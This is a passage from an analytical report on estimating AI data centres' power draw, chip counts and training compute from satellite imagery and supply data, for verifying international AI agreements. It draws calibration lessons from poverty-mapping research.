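
Fans can keep surface temperature from rising in step with the load, so an analyst still can't rely on temperature to estimate the load. According to the airflow formula in the previous section, 5,000 kilograms of air per second carries away 50 MW when it warms by 10 °C. If the load falls to 25 MW and the fans move half as much air, the air still warms by 10 °C, so the deck may look equally warm at both loads. If the chillers stop, the flow of warm air stops too and the deck cools towards the temperature of its surroundings. A thermal image is therefore better at showing whether equipment is running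 than how hard it is working.

Sunlight can also make a dark roof look hot when nothing under it is switched on. At midday, it can deliver as much as 1 MW to a 1,000-square-metre deck, about 16 times the extra radiation in the example. Images taken at night avoid most of this problem, especially several hours after sunset.

Resolution determines whether an analyst can see the equipment separately. A 100-metre Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square metres, so the chiller deck fills a tenth of it. A deck 10 °C warmer than the rest of the pixel raises the average temperature by only about 1 °C, and a change in the roof or car park could do the same. At 3.5 metres, the deck covers about 80 pixels, enough to compare one row of chillers with another. The models scored low on river- and sea-cooled power plants, where they had to rely on faint smoke and heat, which suggests that coarse thermal images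 are of limited use even at very large sites.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes the commercial case for finer images. The company claims its 3.5-metre images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which buildings are active. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where it says heat from cooling systems and electrical equipment distinguishes active parts from dormant ones. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company hopes to offer up to 20 passes a day with a future group of satellites.

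These are a seller's claims about its own product. SatVu gives no estimate in megawatts for Rockdale and does not compare the image with meter readings. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thermal infrared does not pass through thick cloud. The image came out in January 2026, before HotSat-2 launched, so it isn't a test of the new satellite.

At Abilene, SynMax took thermal images from a drone, which can get much closer than a satellite. It reported heat across all the cooling equipment at the first two buildings and called them fully operational. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described both buildings as "likely fully operational" based on an optical image taken on 26 September 2025. The developer, Crusoe, gave 30 September as the official opening date, while a data company cited by SynMax said operations started on 31 July. Warm equipment can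 show that the buildings were running, but not that each was drawing the 120 MW SynMax lists.

### The dispute over warming around data centres

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni et al., 2026) argues that data centres warm the land around them. If they do, free satellite data might reveal how much power a site uses. Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, criticises the study in detail. By his account, it used temperature data for 2004 to 2024 from MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor, and found that the land surface became 2 °C warmer on average after a data centre began operating, and up to 9 °C warmer in extreme cases. The effect was about 1 °C 4.5 km away and reached as far as 10 km.

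Masley argues that the satellites were mostly detecting new buildings. On a sunny day, roofs and car parks can be 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass. Each pixel in the study covered 500 by 500 metres. If a developer covers a tenth of that area with surfaces 20 °C hotter than the grass they replace, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2 °C even if the chips are switched off. Roads, warehouses and houses built nearby could explain why the warming seemed to extend for kilometres.

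Masley also calculated how much waste heat could contribute. Spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, the heat from a 100 MW data centre comes to about 12.5 watts per square metre. The study reported ground 1.5 °C warmer at that distance, which would take at least 15 watts per square metre to maintain, so the waste heat wouldn't be enough even if all of it went into the ground. Masley assumes that 2 to 5 per cent actually reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. That percentage is a rough guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were much higher.

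Masley acknowledges a weak point in his explanation. The study shows temperatures jumping when data centres start operating, but buildings and paving appear over months of construction. He first suggested that roofs and car parks are built last, then dropped the claim about roofs after readers with architectural knowledge objected. He suspects that the opening dates in the study's database are imprecise, but he can't check because the database isn't public. Waste heat doesn't explain the sudden jump well either, because owners usually fill a data centre with servers gradually.

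According to Masley, the study did not compare data centres with other new buildings. Warehouses of similar size would make a good comparison, since they have large roofs and car parks but use little power. If their surroundings warmed just as much, the chips could not be the main cause. Masley also notes that the measured warming varied little between sites, although their power use must have varied enormously. Warming that is about the same at small and large sites can't be used to estimate how much power a site is drawing, whatever its cause.

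### Exhaust from gas turbines

Some data centres generate part of their own power with gas turbines, whose exhaust contains nitrogen dioxide. Satellites can map this gas because it absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. A rise in nitrogen dioxide downwind of a site could show that its turbines are running.

Satellite measurements of exhaust have tracked the output of very large power plants. At Bełchatów in Poland, one of the world's largest coal plants, carbon dioxide emission estimates from nine satellite passes varied much as the plant's reported hourly output did. Researchers also use nitrogen dioxide to confirm where a carbon dioxide signal comes from.

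A data centre's emissions are harder to isolate because TROPOMI, the main European instrument for mapping nitrogen dioxide, has pixels several kilometres across, which can include motorways, factories and other power plants. Wind also carries the gas away from its source. Counting turbines in sharper images is easier. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Memphis site, for example, showed more turbines than its permits allowed. However, an installed turbine may be switched off.

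Even a clear nitrogen dioxide signal would not directly show how much power a site is drawing. The amount of nitrogen dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour depends on the turbine's burners and pollution controls. A catalytic filter can remove most of the nitrogen oxides without reducing the electricity supply. The turbines may also supply only part of the site's power, with the rest coming from the grid.

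### Why night lights carry little information

Night lights, economists' classic proxy for economic activity, are little help in estimating a data centre's power draw because its outdoor lamps are there for security and safety. If a site's chips go from drawing 10 MW to 100 MW, its 100 kW of outdoor lighting stays just as bright.

A site's light can even dim as its power draw rises. Construction crews working at night need floodlights, so a site may be brighter before it opens than afterwards. Workers' housing or a new road nearby could also add light to the same 750-metre pixel.

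For Climate TRACE, Lancellotti and colleagues take the part of a country's total emissions that known facilities don't account for and spread it across the map using proxies such as population and night lights. This gives a plausible guess at where those emissions come from, but does not estimate how much power any particular plant is generating.

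## From power to chips, and from chips to training compute

A site's IT power limits how many chips can run there, but satellite images don't show the chips themselves. To convert megawatts into a number of chips, an analyst has to know which chip model the owner installed and how much power each chip uses. That information comes from product specifications, sales figures and company statements.

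### Dividing power by chips

Epoch AI uses this formula:

chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum rated power of one chip, which manufacturers usually publish. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. It accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. IT overhead is total IT power divided by the power of all the AI servers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, based on Nvidia's reference design for a 72-chip rack and advice from experts. For servers built around other companies' chips, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover both overheads, a figure that also comes from the Nvidia rack. It therefore assumes that Google's and Huawei's servers use about the same proportion of extra power as Nvidia's.

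Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.22 kW with a combined overhead of 1.74, so the site could run about 82,000 of them. The B200, a later Nvidia chip, can use 1,000 watts, or 1.74 kW with overhead, so the site could run about 57,000. But a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these would provide about 144,000 H100-equivalents. Confusing the two chips would make the estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of 1.75, even if the power estimate were perfect.

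Chip specifications can also be misleading. Nvidia advertises the H100's 8-bit speed as 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s, but the chip reaches that speed only when it can skip half the multiplications because the numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern. Epoch AI uses half the advertised speed because, as far as it knows, most large training runs don't use this shortcut. Chip names can cause a similar error. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry usually mean 50,000 B200s when they write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips".

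### Guessing which chip is inside

Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a site contains, so it usually infers them from the site's owner and opening date. It has estimates of which chips each large company acquired in each quarter, and it assumes that chips begin operating one quarter after they are sold. It assumes, for example, that a Microsoft data centre opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s. It assumes that a Google site opened in the first quarter of 2026 contains a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own chips.

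Satellite images help establish when a building opened, and that date informs the estimate of which chips it holds, so misdating the building can lead to the wrong chip type. The method can also become circular, because Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI therefore leaves those figures out when inferring what a site contains.

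The number of chips estimated from a given amount of power depends heavily on who owns the site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. An analyst who read the satellite images of Horinger correctly but applied Omaha's ratio would get about 143,000, which is 76 per cent more than Epoch AI's estimate.

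The Horinger estimate also allows for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips the buildings can hold by about 76 per cent, the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area. That rate is an average for the whole district, so Huawei's racks may be fuller or emptier. If they were all full, the estimate would rise by almost a third.

### More compute in every megawatt

Newer chips usually do more work per watt, so two buildings that look the same from above can differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch AI gives each of the five actual and expected buildings at Omaha 79 MW of IT power. Subtracting each total in its timeline from the next gives the capacity of each building:

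| Omaha building | Starts operating | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The whole site would then have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. All of these figures are estimates, and the tenfold rise from Building 1 to Building 5 comes entirely from the chips that Epoch AI expects Google to install. The forecast also leaves the older buildings' capacity unchanged. If Google replaced Building 1's chips with those expected in Building 5, the building's computing capacity would rise tenfold, while its power and the cooling towers outside could stay the same.

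Capacity per megawatt doesn't always rise. Epoch AI expects Building 6 at Horinger to open in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. It would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, well below the campus's current average. Epoch AI counts each 950DT as about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with roughly three-quarters for the 910C. An analyst who assumed that every new building was more efficient than the last would overestimate Building 6's capacity.

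The general trend toward more efficient chips still weakens any detection method that works only above a fixed amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10 MW, which was enough to power about 10,000 H100s. At that growth rate, a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of 26,000 H100s two years later and 50,000 after about three and a half years. The second figure is the most computing speed Aguirre's proposal would allow in one cluster.

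The world's total capacity is growing even faster, by about 3.3 times a year according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A 10 MW site's capacity therefore rises each year while its share of the world total falls by about half. For a treaty that sets a fixed limit, the rising capacity is what matters. If the aim is only to stop anyone from secretly overtaking the leading developers, the falling share is somewhat reassuring.

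### Totals from chip sales and customs records

Economists who estimate regional incomes from satellite images can check their estimates against national accounts, the official statistics on a country's total income and output. If the regional estimates add up to more than the national total, at least some are too high. Economists often scale all the estimates so that they add up to the national total.

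Chip sales provide a similar check on estimates for data centres, because the sites can't contain more chips than manufacturers have made. Suppose an analyst estimates that a company's three sites hold 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, but sales records show that the company bought only 480,000. Multiplying each estimate by 0.8 brings the total down to 480,000. This works well if the analyst made the same mistake everywhere, such as assuming too new a chip. If the whole error is at one site, scaling makes the other two estimates worse. And if the company has other sites that the analyst doesn't know about, the three sites should add up to less than 480,000.

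The total is easier to estimate than the contents of a single building because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the final packaging of AI chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, customs records can show where they go next.

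Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. A Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts China's share of the chips at about 18 per cent. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, so counting chips without knowing their type would overstate China's capacity.

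ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* builds a total for China from four sources of supply:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
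| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The low end of the total's range is the sum of the four low figures above it, and the high end is the sum of the four high figures. If the four errors are independent, this range is probably too wide, because all four figures are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much capacity China's AI models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total.

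Only the first three sources describe chips in China. They add up to 1.8 million, about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives as Epoch AI's world total. This is close to the 10 per cent from customs records, but the two estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's sales data. The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Epoch AI are probably the same total, which would make them H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.

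Smuggling is the least certain part of the total for chips inside China. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade statistics offer another clue, since two countries should record roughly the same trade between them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not show how many AI chips were in the servers.

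*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the latest figure, which is higher still, at more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s at about 1.2 kW each, and over 2 million if they were all B200s. Even a smuggling estimate can't be converted from power to computing capacity without knowing the type of chip.

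Total chip supply only loosely constrains the estimate for a single site. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei has supplied China with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is 12 per cent of that total, and the mistaken estimate based on Omaha's ratio is 20 per cent. Both are possible, so the total could rule out a figure for Horinger that is far too high, but not one that is 76 per cent too high.

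### The objection from Pilz and Heim

Pilz and Heim doubted in late 2024 that images could reveal either a site's chips or its power use. The cooling model that Epoch AI published a year later largely resolves their doubt about power capacity at sites with visible cooling equipment, but not about actual power draw.

Pilz and Heim are still right about the type of chip. Epoch AI infers the type from the owner, the date and sales records rather than from images, and then gets the number of chips by division. This is enough for a public tracker of large companies' data centres, which can draw on evidence other than images. But a verifier who finds an unknown building with no known owner has nothing to look up, and would have to consider every type of chip that the owner might have obtained.

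The Federation of American Scientists defends the use of images but does not recommend them for "measuring compute or internal activities". It disagrees with Pilz and Heim mostly about how useful a broad estimate of capacity is.

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory onwards would be more useful in an international agreement than tracking data centres. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants would need monitoring, whereas most data centres contain no AI chips. They think an agreement would also benefit from monitoring data centre construction.

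### From chips to training compute

Computing speed shows what a site could do each second. To calculate the total for a training run, an analyst multiplies by utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average, and by time:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take 35 per cent as an assumption. At Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents with a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s each would do:

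81,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, the site would reach 10^25 FLOP, the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, in about two days. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 17 days. Either training run could start and finish between two sharp satellite images.

These times assume that the developer trains the model in 8-bit arithmetic. Many chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and at that speed Horinger would need about four days. Huawei's chips may also fall short of their specifications. ChinaTalk considers their real performance an open question because independent testers have not yet rated them.

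The parties to a treaty would also have to agree on which operations count. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer reports a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer need not be lying, because the smaller figure leaves out the repeated work. An inspector who estimated the total from the hardware would get the larger figure.

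### Training, serving and linked sites

A data centre training a model looks the same from orbit as one running finished models for users, because both use the same chips and cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that the data centres it tracks may be used for experiments, training and running finished models. It often doesn't know which AI company is renting a site, or how much of it, because the contracts are secret. At Omaha, it lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

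Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips might average 40 per cent utilisation in training and 20 per cent in serving, so a site might draw more power when it is training. But satellite images give only a rough estimate of power draw, and a half-empty site that is training could draw as much as a full one that is serving. A developer could also remove the difference by slowing its training to 20 per cent utilisation, though this would double the time or the number of chips needed.

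Training can also make power use swing suddenly, because thousands of chips start and stop together. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, power use across the data centre changed by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A meter at the site could record such swings, but a satellite that photographs the cooling equipment once a day would almost certainly miss them.

Training and serving differ most clearly in the traffic between groups of chips. During training, the groups have to keep exchanging corrections to the model, while in serving each group can work on its own requests and only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that conventional training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B requires about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups as serving does. Inspectors could measure this traffic with devices on the network cables, but it can't be observed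 from outside the building.

Even a perfect way to separate training from serving might not show how much compute went into a model, because developers can use one model to generate training text for the next. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating this text could come to use more compute than the training itself, although the chips doing it behave just as they do when serving users.

Images can't show which sites are working together. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they have the same operator or chip owner, whether or not a network links them. Its compute estimate for a campus may therefore exceed what any one training run can use. A run can also use more compute than any single site has. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using its own fast network.

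Slower connections between sites may be enough. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a small model, with 150 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), performed about as well as with ordinary training when its copies communicated only once every 500 steps. With 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse when the copies communicated every 125 steps and worse still at every 500. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so these experiments are weak evidence about the largest models.

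If the method works at that scale, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would need about 6 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could probably afford it. Baker and colleagues also see decentralised training as a problem for inspections that look for undeclared sites, but they expect whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory to remain useful.

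### Combining the errors

An estimate of training compute multiplies several uncertain quantities, so it is easiest to express each error as a factor. An error factor of 2 means that the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, so multiplying the factors together would exaggerate the total uncertainty. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors can then be combined as the square root of the sum of their squares:

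ln(combined factor) = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

The table uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for power. The other three factors are assumptions. A factor of 2 for chip type corresponds to about 18 months of progress in performance per watt. A factor of 3 for the share of the site's work that went into one training run means that if the estimate is one-third, the true share could be anywhere from one-ninth to all of it.

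| Quantity | Error factor | (ln f)² | Combined factor if this quantity were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| Chip type | 2 | 0.48 | 3.4 |
| Utilisation | 1.5 | 0.16 | 3.8 |
| Share used for the run | 3 | 1.21 | 2.4 |

The squares add up to 1.97, whose square root is 1.40, so the combined factor is e^1.40, or about 4. Multiplying the four factors gives 12.6, which would be right only if every error were as large as its factor and all were in the same direction.

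Suppose Horinger ran for 100 days and a third of its work went into one training run. The estimate would be about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range from 4 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^26. The whole range is above a limit of 10^25 FLOP and below a limit of 10^27. A limit of 10^26 would fall inside the range, so the estimate could not show whether the run had broken it.

Better images would do little to narrow this range. Knowing the site's IT power exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 4.1 to 3.9, while knowing what share of the work went into the run would reduce it to 2.4. An estimate of the site's computing speed has a combined factor of about 2.2, because it avoids the two errors that concern how the chips are used and leaves only power and chip type uncertain.

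## Calibrating on few confirmed sites

Estimates of power or computing speed are only useful to a verifier if the size of their errors is known. Economists measure their errors by comparing their estimates with a large number of surveys. The wealth model that Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues published in 2026 drew on 67,829 neighbourhoods. An early version of the wealth map of 135 countries, *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021), was also checked against census data not used in training, which covered 27 million people in 15 countries.

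Epoch AI covers 96 AI data centres, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, but it has been able to test its cooling model against a documented cooling capacity in only two cases. Two cases can show that the method is workable, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

### Where confirmed sites come from

Public confirmation of a site's capacity comes from a few kinds of documents, and each leaves something open:

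| Source | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Water flow through the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site | Whether the owner built what it planned, and how many towers are spares |
| Utility statement | 150 MW supplied to xAI's first Memphis site, with another 150 MW to follow | Power from turbines on the site, and the share that reaches the chips |
| Company disclosure | Oracle's 618 MW for six buildings at Abilene | What the figure includes, unless the company says so |
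| Grid operator's list | Large new loads announced in 2024 by MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States | Whether the customer ever uses the power |

None of these is a continuous meter reading, so even a site with a confirmed capacity seldom has a confirmed power draw. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. That range is reasonable for a typical site, but a half-empty one could draw far less.

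The documents are also mostly American. US local governments often put permits online, while elsewhere there may be nothing to download. All the examples in the table are from the United States, and Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa account for 36 of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. But Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three sites were Chinese when the database had 86, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

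Most of the cases in which analysts could closely check a power or cooling estimate also come from a few builders: Google, xAI, and the partnership of Crusoe and Oracle. These companies had particular reasons to publish. Oracle was reassuring investors about its deadlines, and the figure for xAI's second Memphis site comes from a stock-market filing. A state-owned developer may have less reason to publish because it may have no investors to reassure.

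### Shrinkage towards the average

The models behind poverty maps tend to overestimate the wealth of the poorest places and underestimate that of the richest. This well-known error, which statisticians call shrinkage, matters especially for verification.

It happens because the model is fitted to minimize squared error. Suppose a village looks as if it should score 80 on a wealth index, but the training data include only one village with that score and thousands with scores around 70. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is then between 70 and 80, which is too low if the village really does score 80.

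For a linear regression, the size of the effect follows from R-squared:

average estimate = mean + R² × (true value − mean)

Least-squares estimates are pulled toward the mean. The errors of the fit are uncorrelated with the estimates, so the covariance between estimates and true values equals the variance of the estimates, which is R-squared times the variance of the true values. At an R-squared of 0.7, a village two standard deviations below the mean is predicted to be only 1.4 standard deviations below it, on average.

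Now take an invented set of data centres with an average power of 120 MW and a standard deviation of 60 MW. A model with an R-squared of 0.7 would put sites that really use 300 MW at 246 MW on average:

120 + 0.7 × (300 − 120) = 246

If a treaty capped sites at 250 MW, most economists' uses of the model would be unaffected, but a verifier using it would wrongly pass more than half of the 300 MW sites.

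Despite shrinkage, the sites that the model estimates at 246 MW have a true average of 246 MW, because the smaller sites it overestimates offset the larger ones it underestimates. This holds only if the sites being checked resemble those used to fit the model. If a verifier has other reasons to suspect that a site is unusually large, the estimate is probably too low.

The cooling model largely avoids this problem because twice as many identical chillers give twice the estimated power, however far that is from the average site. But estimates are still pulled toward the average wherever an analyst fills a gap with a typical value. Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 will be too low for an inefficient site and too high for an efficient one, and an analyst will assume the usual number of spare chillers at a site that has none. The models that estimated power plants' output from vapour had the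 same fault.

### Undoing the shrinkage

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, measured shrinkage on about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries. Their models had an R-squared between 0.74 and 0.76. For each extra point of true wealth, the estimate rose by only 0.79 points on average. If an aid project raised wealth by 5 points, a researcher using these estimates would find a gain of about 4.

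The simplest remedy is to fit a line to places that the model has not been trained on, and then reverse it:

estimate = k × true value + m

corrected estimate = (estimate − m) / k

In the data-centre example, k is 0.7 and m is 36 MW, so an estimate of 246 MW becomes (246 − 36) / 0.7, or 300 MW. But dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the random errors, which raises the typical error across all sites from 33 to 39 MW. The correction therefore improves the estimates for extreme sites but makes the rest less accurate.

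The correction also requires a good estimate of k. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud set aside a fifth of their clusters, nearly 14,000, to estimate it. With 20 confirmed data centres, k would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way. The corrected figure for the 246 MW site could then be anything from 260 MW (if k is 0.9) to 372 MW (if k is 0.5).

The researchers also tried Tweedie's correction, which adjusts each estimate according to how common similar estimates are. They compared both with two existing methods in simulations where they knew the true effect of a project:

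| Method | What it needs | Slope (1 is ideal) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Penalty during training | Retraining the model | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | New ground truth for 10% of places | 0.985 | 0.19 |
| Linear correction | Old ground truth, set aside | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | Old ground truth, set aside | 0.995 | 0.04 |

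The training penalty comes from Nathan Ratledge and colleagues, who used satellite estimates to study the expansion of Uganda's electricity grid. They found that villages connected in 2011 and 2012 had gained 0.15 standard deviations in wealth by 2016, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026). Their method penalises a model for being badly wrong about any one fifth of the wealth distribution. On the real African data, it almost eliminated shrinkage, with a slope of 0.99, but lowered R-squared to between 0.67 and 0.70, the same trade-off as with the linear correction.

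Tweedie's correction also worked well on real surveys. When Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud averaged wealth over districts, the correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In districts with at least 100 clusters, the slope was 0.99. They then compared villages in districts with and without World Bank or Chinese aid projects, once using surveys and once using satellite estimates. The two answers differed by an average of 0.69 points without the correction and 0.57 with it.

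However, the formula printed in the paper doesn't explain these gains. The researchers set k to 1 in the tests, which leaves only a term based on the slope of the distribution of estimates. That term averages about zero within a group, so it should barely change the group's mean. The linear correction is the better one to borrow because it is easier to check and did almost as well in the simulations.

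### What counts as the truth

Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) make a more basic objection in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*. The usual tests, they argue, compare poverty maps with figures that are themselves inaccurate. A survey reaches only a few households in each district, so its poverty rate is also an estimate. Suppose true poverty rates have a variance of 1 and sampling error adds another 0.25. A model that got every district exactly right would still have an R-squared of only 1 − 0.25/1.25, or 0.8.

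To get around this, they treated a very large 2015 Mexican survey as a full census, which gave them a "true" poverty rate for every municipality. They drew 500 samples from it, treated each as an ordinary survey, and used them to make poverty maps with several methods. The machine-learning method was gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. It used census averages, public geographic data or both. The other maps came from traditional statistical methods, some of which need census records for individual households.

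The maps that relied on geographic data did worse than the traditional ones, mainly because measurements taken from above predict poverty only weakly. Even with the same inputs, machine learning gave more biased estimates than traditional methods, especially for the poorest areas. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* also warns against judging maps by their correlation with surveys, because correlation misses any error common to every place.

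In an earlier version of their study, *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) were less critical of machine learning. They concluded that it could rival traditional methods when given good data, although maps based on public geographic data still did poorly. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) used a similar design and got a more favourable result. They drew samples from full censuses in four developing countries, combined them with public geographic data and found that all three machine-learning methods they tried beat a traditional linear model.

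Differences in the countries and the traditional methods may explain much of the disagreement. A method can also be more accurate overall but more biased at the extremes, as the uncorrected estimates were in the data-centre example. That bias matters more than overall accuracy when the goal is to find the poorest districts or the largest data centres.

Ground truth for data centres can contain errors, just as survey data can. Oracle's figure of 200 MW at Abilene, for example, was ambiguous but probably referred to IT power. An analyst who correctly estimated 300 MW of facility power, but took Oracle's figure to be facility power too, would have recorded an error of 50 per cent. A few such mistakes would hardly matter among thousands of sites, but with only five sites, one could lead the analyst to change a correct model.

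### Crossing borders

Poverty models vary a good deal in how well they work in a new country. *Poverty Mapping* describes a 2017 study by Andrew Head and colleagues, who used the night-lights transfer method to predict 11 measures of development in Rwanda, Nigeria, Haiti and Nepal. The method worked for asset wealth, with an R-squared between 0.51 and 0.74, but they concluded that it could not easily be applied to other countries or measures. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) reports much better results. In Angola, R-squared was 0.91 for a model trained on that country alone and 0.88 for one trained across countries. In Mali, it was 0.90 and 0.87. Training across countries can even help, because it provides more data.

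Those African models were trained on surveys from many countries, but the visual rules for data centres come mostly from the United States. The Federation of American Scientists based its rules on American hyperscale sites, with some examples from abroad, and leaves a comparison between countries to future research. Epoch AI notes that when a Chinese substation is indoors, cables still come out of the building. An analyst trained on American images could miss the cables, mistake the building for a storage shed and conclude that the site had no large grid connection.

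A rule learned in one climate can also fail in another. A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter its water is than the outside air. With water at 45 °C, the same unit removes about twice as much heat when the air is at 25 °C as when it is at 35 °C. A builder in a country with cool summers could therefore install half as many units for the same load, and a rule fitted to sites in Texas would underestimate the site's power by half. Unlike the link between family wealth and metal roofs, this difference is one that analysts can calculate in advance.

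Economists test for such problems by fitting a model without one country's data and then testing it on that country. Analysts could do the same with companies, fitting the cooling model to the sites of all companies but one and testing it on the sites of the company left out. There are currently too few confirmed sites for the result to mean much.

### Change over time

Poverty maps are weak at measuring change, but this is less of a problem for data centres. A campus can double in size within a year, and the same analyst can compare the same type of chiller in images from before and after.

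Suppose a site goes from 50 chillers to 100, and the analyst assumes 1 MW per chiller when the real figure is 1.2 MW. The estimate rises from 50 to 100 MW, while the actual figure rises from 60 to 120 MW. Both estimates are 17 per cent too low, but the analyst still correctly concludes that the site has doubled. This works only for changes that are visible from outside, and a switch to faster chips may not be visible.

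A harder problem is that calibration goes out of date. The largest AI sites now often have too little backup generation to cover their peak power, so a rule that estimates power from generators, fitted to older sites, would underestimate many new ones. Economists may soon have a similar problem, because the surveys behind most African poverty maps depended on the US aid agency USAID. After its funding was cut, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud thought new rounds were unlikely.

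### Correcting an average with a few confirmed sites

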